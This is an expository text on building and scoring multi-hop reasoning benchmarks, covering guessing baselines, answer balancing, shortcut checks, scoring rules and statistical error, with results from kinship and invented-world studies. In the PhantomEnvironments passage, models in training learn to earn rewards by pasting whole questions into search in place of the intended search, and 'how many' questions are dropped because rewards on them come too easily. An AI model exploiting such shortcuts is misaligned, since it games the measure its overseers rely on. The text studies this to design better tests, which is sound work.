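| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

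The answers GPT-5 listed were usually right, but with shared names it missed more than half of the correct answers. Most of its failures involved information that its searches never found, and only 12% involved answers that it retrieved but left out of its final list. When Ji and colleagues had the model work out the question's possible meanings before searching, its recall on shared names rose by 0.13, but exact match improved little. Giving it a tool for querying Wikidata directly made its results much worse, because it often wrote invalid queries.

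The exact-match scores are low partly because the reference lists contain errors. For questions with unique names, human checkers judged about 92% of the sampled entities correct. If the errors were spread evenly, only about 46% of lists with 8.8 entities would be entirely correct, and a flawless model would fail on the rest. The errors probably cluster in fewer lists, so the best possible score is likely higher than 46%. An invented world doesn't have this problem, since the program that generates the world also determines every answer.

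It is also unclear how much of the drop in GPT-5's recall, from 0.71 to 0.48, is due to the shared names. The two halves of the test contain different questions. Also, someone who asks about *City of God* most likely means the famous 2002 film, so a model that covers only that film may be making a sensible guess. Asking the same questions again with the film's year added would show how many answers the model misses only because of the shared name.

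## Balancing answers and blocking shortcuts

A question with exactly one answer can still be easy to guess. In some worlds, guessing gets easier as the chain gets longer, so a model's accuracy could rise with the number of hops even if the model follows none of them.

### Guessing in the 125-person company

The company in the earlier example has 125 people: a chief executive, 4 vice-presidents, 20 managers and 100 staff. A benchmark could ask for "the boss of X", "the boss of the boss of X" and so on, for every employee X who has one. The *constant-guess baseline* is the score a program would earn by always giving the most frequent answer.

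| Hops up | Questions | Possible answers | Questions with the most frequent answer | Constant-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 25 | 5 | 4% |
| 2 | 120 | 5 | 25 | 21% |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100% |

At two hops, each vice-president is the answer to 25 questions about staff, and the chief executive is the answer to 20 questions about managers. At three hops, every answer is the chief executive. The guessing program's accuracy would therefore rise from 4% at one hop to 100% at three, even though questions with more hops are supposed to be harder.

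A designer can balance the answers by keeping the same number of questions for each, but with $m$ possible answers this cannot lower the baseline below $1/m$. The chief executive is the answer to only 20 two-hop questions, so the designer drops five questions for each vice-president and keeps 100 in total. This lowers the baseline only from 21% to 20%, because there are still only five possible answers. At three hops there is one possible answer, so the baseline stays at 100% whichever questions are kept.

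### Adding candidates

The number of possible answers shrinks because reporting lines converge. If two employees have the same boss, each further hop up also leads to the same person for both. Along any chain of single-valued relations, the number of possible answers never rises from one hop to the next.

One way to slow the convergence is to give each manager fewer direct reports and add more levels. If every manager has two direct reports instead of five, a company with six levels below the chief executive has 127 people, about the same as before. It has 120 three-hop questions with 15 possible answers, each correct for eight questions, so the baseline falls from 100% to 7%.

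Another option is to add a relation that doesn't converge. Suppose the 125 employees form a single ring in which each person mentors the next. Following "mentor of" then leads from 125 starting points to 125 different answers, whether the question takes one hop or ten, and the baseline stays at 0.8%. Chains that also include "boss of" will converge somewhat, but more slowly than chains that use only "boss of".

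Questions can also go up the reporting chain and then down. "Who are the other direct reports of X's boss?" has a different answer set for each of the 124 people with a boss, so any fixed list is correct for only one of them. Without the word "other", all five members of a team would share one answer set, and the baseline would return to 4%. The drawback is that the model has to give a list.

Finally, the designer can draw each question from a different company with new names, so that always guessing the same name rarely works. But a model can still pick out the chief executive, the only person in the prompt who doesn't report to anyone, without looking for X. If all the companies have the same four levels, this shortcut answers every three-hop question. Varying the number of levels and the level where the question starts would make it unreliable.

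### Correcting a score for guessing

A standard correction assumes that the model follows the chain correctly on a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. If its guesses are right at a rate $g$, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)g$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}.$$

A model that gets 60% right at both one and two hops in the original company has a corrected score of 58% at one hop and 49% at two. At three hops, $g$ is 1, so the formula divides by zero. This is reasonable, since we can't use those questions to tell reasoning from guessing.

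The weak point is the assumption that a model that can't follow the chain guesses correctly at exactly the rate $g$. A model that stops one hop early will name X's boss instead of the boss's boss and always be wrong, so it will score below $g$. Another model may rule out some candidates and score above $g$.

Both problems can arise in Pashby's kinship test, which has 15 nearly balanced relations and therefore a baseline of about 7%. The prompt gives the sex of the person whose relation the model must name. If the labels other than "cousin" divide evenly into male and female, guessing from sex alone would raise the baseline to about 13%. But a model that doesn't know the list of accepted labels can't reach even 7% by guessing. In answer-only tests with ordinary kinship words, Pashby found that 106 of 500 answers from Qwen3.8-27B were not on the list, many of them short kinship words such as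 "sister" or "father". It is therefore safer to report the raw score and the baseline alongside any corrected score.

### Shortcuts that survive balanced totals

A benchmark can have the same number of questions for every answer and still give the answer away in other ways:

- The last relation word can reveal the answer's sex. "Who is the brother of the mother of Finn?" must have a male answer, which leaves three of the six other people in Finn's family.
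- A surname can reveal the family. In a world of five ten-person families, each with its own surname, a question that uses only family relations has nine candidates instead of 49.
- The answer may always be in the same position. If a story lists its facts in the order of the chain, the answer is the last name in it.
- The length of the chain may predict the label. If every step goes from child to parent, two steps always mean "grandparent" and three always mean "great-grandparent".

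These clues also combine. Someone who knows both the surname and the sex has only four or five candidates left in the ten-person family.

The last item on the list is hard to remove completely, as Chen (2026) explains in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*. Chen trained small neural networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, so one can vary how many rounds of processing they get before answering. One network read shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", some of them irrelevant, and then had to decide whether a claim such as "Alice is the sibling of Eve" was correct.

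The test counts a step up to a parent as +1 and a step down to a child as −1, and the total determines the relation. A total of 0 means "sibling", for example. (This is simpler than real kinship, since two steps up and two down also total 0 but would normally lead to a cousin.) If all the steps went in the same direction, a model could find the total by counting relation words, so Chen made each chain change direction once. With $K$ steps, of which $u$ go up, the total is

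$$u - (K - u) = 2u - K.$$

Since $2u$ is always even, the total has the same parity as $K$. A chain of four steps can therefore end at a sibling or a grandparent, but never at a parent. This lets a model reject "parent" from the chain's length alone, without tracing who is related to whom.

If half the claims in a test are true and the false ones are equally likely to be odd or even, a model that accepts every claim of the right parity would be correct on all the true claims and half the false ones. It would score 75% instead of 50%. Chen prevented this by giving every false claim the same parity as the correct relation, such as "grandparent" where "sibling" is correct. The parity rule then accepts every claim and scores 50%.

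After training on chains of two to five steps, the network got 82% of five-step questions right with 12 rounds of processing. It got at least 66% right on six- and seven-step chains when it had enough rounds, but fell close to 50% on nine-step chains. Chen concludes that the network must be tracing the chain, because parity no longer helps. However, the network scored 70% on five-step chains after a single round, which is probably too few to follow five links in sequence, so some other shortcut may remain.

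Chen treats a similar result as a warning sign in another test, which asks whether a path exists between two points in a graph. In that test, the network's design lets information travel only one link per round. One round isn't enough to determine whether two points 12 links apart are connected, so the network should score 50% after that round. A network that Chen trained to answer only after its last round did score 50%. Two others that also received feedback on their answers after every round scored 65% and 69%, perhaps by using the number of links in the graph or at the starting point. These two failed on 10-link paths, while the first network scored 84% on them with enough rounds. In the family test, each round covers the whole text, so no strict limit applies and the 70% is only a hint of a shortcut.

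### Checks for shortcuts

A designer can look for shortcuts by withholding something that a solver should need, or by changing something that shouldn't matter.

| Check | What the solver receives | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question without the facts | A score above the constant-guess baseline |
| Last relation only | The final relation word and a list of people | A score above the constant-guess baseline |
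| Removed link | The question and facts, with one link of the chain missing | The original answer, given as often as before |
| Shuffled facts | The same facts in a random order | A large drop in accuracy |
| Random walk | The graph and the anchor, but not the question | Frequent arrival at the answer |

The first two checks need only a simple program or a small trained model. If either gets a high score, the benchmark has a problem, but a low score doesn't rule one out. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no solver could detect from only part of the input. They also found such patterns in SNLI, a real dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Other researchers had labelled some of its examples "hard" because a model that saw only the second sentence failed on them.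 Adding trivial patterns from the first sentence let such a model solve 15% of them. In a kinship benchmark, a solver could use a pattern of this kind by matching the anchor's surname to another surname in the story, which requires both the question and the story but doesn't require following any relations.

A high score without the facts also doesn't prove that a model ignores the facts when it has them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports an experiment on the same type of sentence task, in which researchers edited the context so that models without access to it would fail. Models that could read the context still got most of the edited examples right. A question-only score is therefore evidence about the benchmark. To find out whether a particular model uses the facts, researchers need to change them and check whether its answer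 changes accordingly.

#### Removing a link

If a model gives the same answer after the designer removes a necessary fact, it can't have relied on that fact. A changed answer is weaker evidence that it did, because the model may have reacted to signs of editing instead of the broken chain.

In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts in tests of whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. They scored each system by how often it ranked the complete set above the broken one, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, scored 0.92 when the broken set lacked one hop. Its score fell to 0.57 when the researchers instead replaced the bridge entity in the later passage with another entity.

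That replacement left a different clue. In a separate experiment on 2,214 pairs from *HotpotQA*, a language model rated how probable the text of each passage was, one passage at a time. It scored 0.997 without being given the chain, presumably because the new name looked out of place. The 11 systems meant to judge the evidence scored between 0.73 and 0.998.

Han and colleagues therefore added a control in which they made the replacement in both passages. Finn's family shows how this works:

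- Original: Finn's mother is Cora. Cora's brother is Dan.
- Broken: Finn's mother is Cora. Hana's brother is Dan.
- Control: Finn's mother is Hana. Hana's brother is Dan.

The control is an edited text with an intact chain. A system that checks the chain should rate the control well above the broken version and about as high as the original. On a further set of 2,276 *HotpotQA* pairs, five of the six trained systems responded more strongly to the edit than to the broken chain. This comparison puts the systems at a slight disadvantage, because the control changes two passages and the broken version changes only one.

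The control itself can introduce a new clue. Han and colleagues rejected 125 of the 463 candidate pairs in one set because the edit had changed how many words the earlier passage shared with the question.

An invented world makes this check easier. The program can change the link in the graph and regenerate all the text from the same templates, so no name looks less natural than another. Redirecting the link is better than deleting it, because a deletion still shortens the text and may leave Cora as the only person without a brother. The program should also search the new graph for other routes to the old answer.

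#### Changing the order and the wording

Shuffling the facts tests whether a model relies on their position. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes a shortcut that worked on examples with a fixed template but failed when the premises were in random order. A small drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because shuffled facts may be more difficult to connect even for a model that follows every link.

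Rewording the questions can expose a similar dependence. Hernandez and colleagues trained the navigation program MINERVA on multi-hop questions about Hinton's two families, all in the "of" form. The program's top answer was right on 94% of test questions in that form but only 20% of reworded ones. On MQuAKE-ST, a dataset about real entities with more varied question templates, its score fell only from 88% to 86%.

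#### Walking at random

A random walk shows how often the shape of the graph alone leads to the answer. The walker starts at the anchor, chooses each link with equal probability and stops after a fixed number of steps. The chance of any particular route is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose Finn's family graph stores only parents, children, siblings and spouses. Finn has links to his two parents, and Cora has links to five people, including her brother Dan. The chance of reaching Dan in two steps is

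$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{5} = 10\%.$$

Picking one of the seven family members at random would do better, at 14%, so a random walk supplements the constant guess rather than replacing it.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated this baseline for several datasets. The table includes the average number of links available at each step of the intended path. The PathQuestion figures are for the small graphs supplied with the questions.

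| Dataset | Links available | Walks that end at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's families | 6.4 | 9.1% |
| MetaQA (films) | not reported | 6.9% |
| MQuAKE-ST, single answer | 45.1 | 0.6% |
| MQuAKE-ST, multiple answers | 83.4 | 0.6% |
| PathQuestion | 3.9 | 18.0% |
| PathQuestion-Large | 3.6 | 58.3% |
| WC2014 (football) | 34.4 | 14.7% |

PathQuestion-Large has the highest baseline, so a system that scored 77% on it would have a corrected score of only 45%. Its graph is sparse and has 411 types of relation, but Hernandez and colleagues point out that difficulty also depends on how much of the graph a walk can reach and how many answers count as correct. WC2014 offers many links to choose from but isn't hard to guess, because its questions take at most two hops and can have several correct answers. In Hinton's families, the walk never leaves the anchor's family of 12, and picking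 one of those 12 people at random would be right 8.3% of the time.

The same walk can help in judging whether a system took the intended path. Hernandez and colleagues counted the links they would have to add, remove or replace to turn a system's path into the recorded one. On Hinton's families, MINERVA was 94% accurate, but its paths needed an average of 2.2 changes. Random walks needed 2.5, and a program that knew the answer and took the shortest path to it needed 2.1. SQUIRE, another navigation program, needed only 1.7, but its top answer was right only 41% of the time.

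MINERVA's detours may be legitimate, because Hinton's graph stores uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces directly, so a question can have several valid routes. On the single-answer version of MQuAKE-ST, MINERVA needed 0.8 changes, compared with 3.4 for random walks.

### Balancing several features at once

Balancing one feature of a benchmark can unbalance another. Suppose a designer has 600 questions, each of which takes two or four hops and has a man or a woman as the answer. Men and women are equally common as answers, but 400 questions take two hops and 200 take four. The table compares three ways to choose a subset.

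| Questions | All | Half the two-hop questions dropped | Every group cut to the smallest | Groups capped at four times the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops, man | 120 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Two hops, woman | 280 | 140 | 20 | 80 |
| Four hops, man | 180 | 180 | 20 | 80 |
| Four hops, woman | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 80 | 260 |
| Share of answers that are men | 50% | 60% | 50% | 62% |

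Dropping half the two-hop questions balances the number of hops but raises the share of answers that are men to 60%. Balancing both totals wouldn't be enough, because a model could still learn a link between hop count and gender. In the full set, half the answers are men, but men make up 90% of the four-hop answers. Cutting every combination of hop count and gender, called a *cell*, to the size of the smallest removes this link but also removes 520 of the 600 questions.

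In PhantomEnvironments, Kabra and colleagues use this method for questions that combine up to seven hops with up to three filters, such as "whose hobby is reading". They group questions that have the same number of hops and the same number of filters, then cut every group to the size of the smallest. In another set, which includes comparisons of people's ages, the smallest group is so small that they let the others be up to four times its size. They also remove all "how many" questions, because a model in training could too easily earn rewards on them without searching.

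Balancing more features quickly becomes difficult. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies logic problems that give some facts and rules about a person and ask whether a further statement follows. Adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the number of rules helps predict the answer. In the paper's data, the answer was "true" for 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80.

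Dropping "true" problems until each group was half true and half false would have left 6,822 problems with 38 rules but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80 rules. To balance the answers and keep the number of problems even across rule counts, the researchers had to generate ten times as many problems as they needed, and they still balanced only those with up to 80 rules.

If a fraction $p$ of the problems in a group are true, and $p$ is above one half, the generator has to produce about

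$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many as the designer wants to keep. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, which requires about 5.5 times as many. Fixing the average length of the rules as well raised the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 raised them to 99.1% and 55.6.

BERT, trained on these problems, did use the number of rules as a clue. On six-step problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% on the original distribution to 88.3% on the balanced one. A second generator first set which statements would be provable and then drew rules to fit, whereas the first drew rules and then computed the answers. The same model got only 57% of the second generator's six-step problems right. Training on the balanced data, which removed the rule-count clue, raised this to 68%, so most of the errors remained.

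Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such patterns from training data is infeasible. Removing them from a test set is more manageable because the set can be much smaller. If 55.6 questions must be generated for each one kept, a designer who wants 500 has to generate about 28,000, which is easy for a program that computes its own answers. A language model that has never been exposed to the benchmark also can't have learned its particular patterns, unless it was trained on output from the same generator.

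Balancing can't remove a shortcut that every question in a cell allows. In the balanced PhantomEnvironments questions, a filter such as an exact date of birth may fit so few people that pasting the whole question into the search tool finds the right article immediately. Kabra and colleagues found that models trained on these questions learned to do this instead of searching for one person at a time. A designer could make that search less useful by filtering on details that many people share, then checking that the full question still has only one answer.

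## Scoring, and results when the facts are in the prompt

A scoring rule determines how much a partly correct answer is worth, and this can change which of two models appears to reason better.

### Exact match and F1

"Who are the grandchildren of Ada?" has the answer set {Finn, Gia}. *Exact match* gives a point only to an answer that lists both of them and nobody else. *F1* gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of the listed names that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct names that the answer lists). If $A$ is the set of names in the model's answer and $G$ is the answer set, then

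$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap G|}{|A| + |G|}.$$

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn, Gia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn, Gia, Dan | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Finn | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All seven people in the family | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each question asks for a person's two grandchildren. One model always finds one and misses the other, while a second model gets half the questions completely right and the rest completely wrong. The first model scores 67% on F1 and 0% on exact match, while the second scores 50% on both.

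F1 also rewards long lists. On a question with one answer, listing all seven people scores 0.25, while naming one of them at random scores 0.14 on average. It therefore helps to report both measures, as Sun and Kazakov did for KinshipQA. When the answer set is empty and the model correctly answers "nobody", the F1 formula gives 0/0, so the designer has to choose a score for that case or leave such questions out.

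The scoring program also has to find the names in the model's text. It needs a rule for answers such as "Finn's uncle is Dan", for answers that break off halfway, and for reasonable words that aren't on the list of accepted labels.

### Why accuracy falls as chains get longer

The simplest model of a long chain has a single number, the probability $p$ that a model gets any one step right. If the steps succeed or fail independently and one mistake spoils the answer, accuracy on a chain of $k$ steps is

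$$p^k.$$

With $p = 0.95$, accuracy is 77% at five steps and 60% at ten.

Real results can follow this curve closely. In *Reason Popper-ly*, GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning about CLUTRR's family stories and then chose one of 21 relations. The table compares its accuracy with $0.945^k$, taking the middle of each range as $k$. The last column shows results when GPT-5.4 only extracted the stated facts and a program combined them.

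| Facts in the chain | GPT-5.4 alone (%) | $0.945^k$ (%) | GPT-5.4 extracts, program combines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
| 4–5 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| 6–7 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 71.8 |
| 8–10 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 69.5 |

The last column also falls, by 23 points, even though a program did all the combining. The paper attributes those failures mainly to mistakes in extracting the facts and building the graph, and CLUTRR's faulty labels may account for some of them. Longer stories contain more to misread, so these results don't establish that GPT-5.4 follows the chain one link at a time and gets each link right 94.5% of the time.

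The curve also doesn't show whether each step is a fact or a combination of facts. Joining $k$ facts takes $k - 1$ combinations, and a curve with $p = 0.933$ per combination fits GPT-5.4's scores about as well as one with $p = 0.945$ per fact.

Some of the errors were certainly mistakes in combining relations. In a third version, a program checked each combination in the model's written reasoning against a table of kinship rules, corrected any wrong one and had the model continue from there. This raised accuracy on the longest chains from 59.9% to 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.9% to 71.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Checking the written steps is more informative than fitting a curve to the final scores.

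#### The Personal Relation Task

A curve of the same shape can also come from averaging different tasks. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) used worlds of six people linked as friends, enemies, parents and children. Each prompt gave all the links and a worked example, then a phrase such as "the friend of the parent of Amber". The model had to name the person in half the prompts and translate the phrase into a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), in the other half.

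Each task had an English version and a version that used arbitrary letters for the people and relations. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, each received 1,280 prompts. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Relations in the phrase | Name the person, English (%) | Name the person, letters (%) | Write the formula, English (%) | Write the formula, letters (%) | All prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
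| 2 | 96.5 | 84.0 | 97.8 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 66.8 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 95.0 | 58.0 | 97.5 | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| 5 | 86.5 | 55.8 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 82.4 |

The last column stays within a point of $0.962^k$, but none of the four tasks fits such a curve that closely. Accuracy barely changes on writing the formula in English, which requires only rearranging the words of the phrase, without using the facts. Accuracy on naming the person in English stays almost level up to four relations and then drops. On the version with letters, it drops early and then flattens. Evelo and colleagues point out that a longer phrase is harder to parse and also takes more steps, so the decline could come from the language, the steps or both.

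The letters made a large difference to some models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B named the right person for 99% of the English phrases with four relations but 20% of those with letters. Picking one of the six people at random would be right 17% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, got 80% with letters. Whether the phrase used "of" or "'s" made no consistent difference across models.

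Evelo and colleagues also tested 32 people on phrases with two relations. With letters, people named the right person 81% of the time but wrote the right formula only 53% of the time. The models did better on the formula (94%) than on the person (84%). Evelo and colleagues say this supports the view that language models lack the connection between words and things that people acquire through experience.

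The human result may have a simpler explanation. People chose the person from a drop-down menu but had to type the formula in a notation that few of them use. With English words, they did slightly better on the formula (89%) than on the person (84%). The models' trouble with letters is harder to explain away, since they had a worked example and could write out their steps.

#### When step-by-step work doesn't give this curve

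A model that does follow every link may still not match $p^k$. Suppose it gets every step right in half the families and 90% of the steps right in the others, perhaps because their names are confusing. Its average success per step is 95%, but at ten steps it scores

$$\frac{1 + 0.9^{10}}{2} \approx 67\%$$

instead of 60%. Errors can also cancel. In the company of 125 people, a model that picks the wrong manager for an employee can still end at the right chief executive. And a model that checks its work may catch a mistake before answering, so one bad step doesn't have to spoil the result.

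### Many questions about one world

A designer can generate hundreds of questions about a single family, but a model's answers to them aren't independent. If the model misreads the sentence "Cora is Finn's mother", it may fail every question whose chain goes through her. An unusually large family, or one whose members have similar names, makes all the questions about it harder.

A standard formula estimates how many independent questions a set is worth. With $n$ questions in total, $m$ questions about each world and a correlation of $\rho$ between scores from the same world, the effective sample size is

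$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions from 10 worlds, with a within-world correlation of 0.05. The effective sample is

$$\frac{500}{1 + 49 \times 0.05} \approx 145.$$

If the model gets 60% right, the standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 2.2 points for 500 independent questions. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 8 points either side of the score instead of 4.

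Adding questions about the same 10 worlds wouldn't help much, because the effective sample can't exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200. Spreading the 500 questions over 50 worlds would raise the effective sample to 345 and lower the standard error to 2.6 points. PhantomWiki's 2025 experiment used 500 questions from each of three worlds at every world size. With the same assumed correlation, those 1,500 questions would be worth about 58 independent ones.

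The correlation is something researchers can measure after the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error. For each world $c$, subtract the model's overall average score from its score on each question, add up the differences and call the total $D_c$. With $n$ questions in all, the clustered standard error is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

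If the model does unusually well or badly on a whole world, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller found that it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled on a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

Ten worlds may be too few for this correction to work well, because it has to estimate how much worlds vary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises such intervals for small evaluations with grouped questions and compares them with a Bayesian method that models the groups directly. For someone who invents the worlds, it is easier to generate more of them and ask fewer questions about each.

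Comparing two models, or two versions of a prompt, takes fewer questions if both get the same ones. Some questions are hard for both, and subtracting the scores question by question cancels that difficulty. For example, if two models each have a standard error of 2.2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points if their scores are uncorrelated, but 2.2 points if the correlation is 0.5.

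### The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap

Pashby followed both pieces of advice in a kinship test from September 2026. The test has one question about each of its 500 family graphs, and each question appears once with ordinary words and once with defined nonsense words. In one problem, "Ben is a parent of Eric" becomes nuk(Ben, Eric), while the question and the correct answer (an English kinship word) stay the same.

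Pashby uses the term "concrete–arbitrary gap" for the difference in accuracy between the versions. The table gives the results when the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3.8-Max is a hosted model from Alibaba, and the other three ran on a single consumer graphics card.

| Model | Ordinary words (%) | Nonsense words (%) | Gap (points) | Graphs right only with ordinary words | Graphs right only with nonsense words |
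|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 203 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 | 135 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 | 64 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 32 | 5 |

McNemar's test uses the last two columns and ignores every graph on which the model got both versions right or both wrong. Qwen3.8-Max got one version right and the other wrong on 37 graphs, split 32 to 5. If the wording made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one it got right, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 times in a million. The other three splits would be far less likely.

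The test shows that the gaps are real for this population of graphs, but it doesn't show that they are spread evenly across relations. The 66 great-aunt and great-uncle graphs account for most of Qwen3.8-Max's gap. On the other 434, it got 428 right with ordinary words and 422 with nonsense words, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other three models still had gaps of 9 to 42 points on those 434 graphs.

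#### Invalid answers

Qwen3.8-27B gave answers outside the 15 accepted relations more often in the nonsense version, where only 253 of its answers were valid, compared with 394 in the ordinary version. The other three models rarely did this. Pashby counted all such answers as wrong, including "grandchild" where the list had only "grandson" and "granddaughter". A model that answered "grandchild" may have reasoned correctly about the family but failed to use an accepted label.

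Among valid answers, Qwen3.8-27B was right on 82.0% of the ordinary problems and 57.3% of the nonsense ones, which narrows the gap from 35.6 points to 24.7. These two percentages aren't directly comparable either, because they come from different sets of graphs. Counting every invalid answer as correct in both versions, which is far too generous, would still leave a gap of 7 points. So the model did worse with nonsense words, but the 35.6-point gap partly reflects its choice of labels.

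#### More room to reason

Pashby also varied how many tokens of reasoning the models could produce, from 32 to 512. The table compares the largest allowance with the original runs in which the reasoning channel was off. (In those runs, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B often wrote out their working in the answer anyway, so their scores differ from the stricter ones above.)

| Model | Reasoning off, ordinary (%) | Reasoning off, nonsense (%) | 512 tokens, ordinary (%) | 512 tokens, nonsense (%) |
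|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2 | 39.8 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.8 | 82.4 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

The gap almost disappeared in the three local models, mainly because they got better at the nonsense version. Qwen3.8-Max's gap also shrank, but partly because its accuracy with ordinary words fell. Gemma 4 31B did better than Qwen3.8-Max on both versions at this setting. This isn't a fair ranking, though, because the systems enforce the token limit differently.

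All four models did worse on the nonsense version when limited to 32 reasoning tokens than with the reasoning channel off. Pashby suggests that the limit may have forced them to answer before they had finished working. Also, turning the channel off had not really stopped two of the models from writing out their reasoning.

#### Showing the permitted answers

A follow-up experiment tested two of the models on a harder set of graphs with added distractors, again with the reasoning channel off. Pashby used three instructions. The first required an English relation as the answer but didn't list the options. The second listed the 15 permitted labels. The third assigned a letter to each label and required the letter as the answer.

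| Model | Instruction | Ordinary words (%) | Nonsense words (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No list | 61.2 | 49.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Labels listed | 78.8 | 88.6 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Letters | 87.2 | 89.0 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No list | 92.0 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Labels listed | 95.6 | 91.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Letters | 99.4 | 99.0 | 0.4 |

Listing the labels reversed the gap in Qwen3.8-27B, which then did better with nonsense words than with ordinary ones. In Gemma 4 31B, the gap shrank from 35.6 points to 4.0. Fewer invalid answers might fully explain the change in Qwen, but not in Gemma, which rarely gave any in the main experiment. A list of kinship words may cue the concepts the puzzle is about, or it may turn an open question into a multiple-choice one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

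#### What the pairs don't control

Both versions use the same graph, so the nonsense problems don't involve harder families. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar words, because the nonsense prompts are also longer and state facts in a symbolic form in which the order of the names matters, and the program shuffled the facts separately for each version. A third version that defined parent(x, y) and wrote facts in the form parent(Ben, Eric) would have nearly the same length and form as the nonsense prompt, so comparing those two would better isolate the effect of the word itself.

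Pashby concludes only that the models' ability to solve these problems depends on how the prompt presents them. The models might translate "nuk" into "parent" and then combine relations the same way in both versions, in which case all the extra errors would come from the translation. The graphs also involve only short chains, and most settings had a single run.

The Personal Relation Task gives some independent support, since models tested on it also did worse with arbitrary symbols. The drop persisted even though the models could write out their steps, but they were older models, and letters replaced the people's names as well as the relations.

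### Family-tree tests from 2025

Two tests of earlier models show how much a result can depend on the form of the answer. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o the parent and child links of families with 10, 20 or 40 people. Each question covered a whole relation at once instead of one person. To identify grandsons in a family of 40, a model had to return a 40-by-40 grid with a 1 wherever one person was another's grandson and a 0 everywhere else. The table gives average F1 over 100 families of each size.

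| Relation | DeepSeek-R1, 10 people | 20 people | 40 people | GPT-4o, 10 people | 20 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Grandson | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aunt | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Paternal great-aunt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek-R1's fall from 0.92 to zero may reflect incomplete output rather than a collapse in reasoning. The scoring rule gave zero to any grid that was malformed or had the wrong number of rows or columns. According to So and colleagues, the model's output at 40 people often broke off before the grid was complete. DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.89 on the question about sisters supports this explanation, because that question used the same kind of family but needed only 40 values, one per person, instead of 1,600. The zeros are therefore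 weak evidence about whether the model could have named one person's grandsons in a family of 40.

So and colleagues attribute the low scores on great-aunts to the relation's greater complexity. The definition may also have contributed. The paper's formula defines a "paternal great-aunt" as a sister of either grandfather. Most English speakers would understand the term as an aunt of one's father, which includes the sisters of the father's mother and excludes those of the mother's father. The sample prompt, which is about grandsons, doesn't define its relation. If the great-aunt prompt didn't either, a model that used the ordinary meaning would have lost marks despite reasoning correctly.

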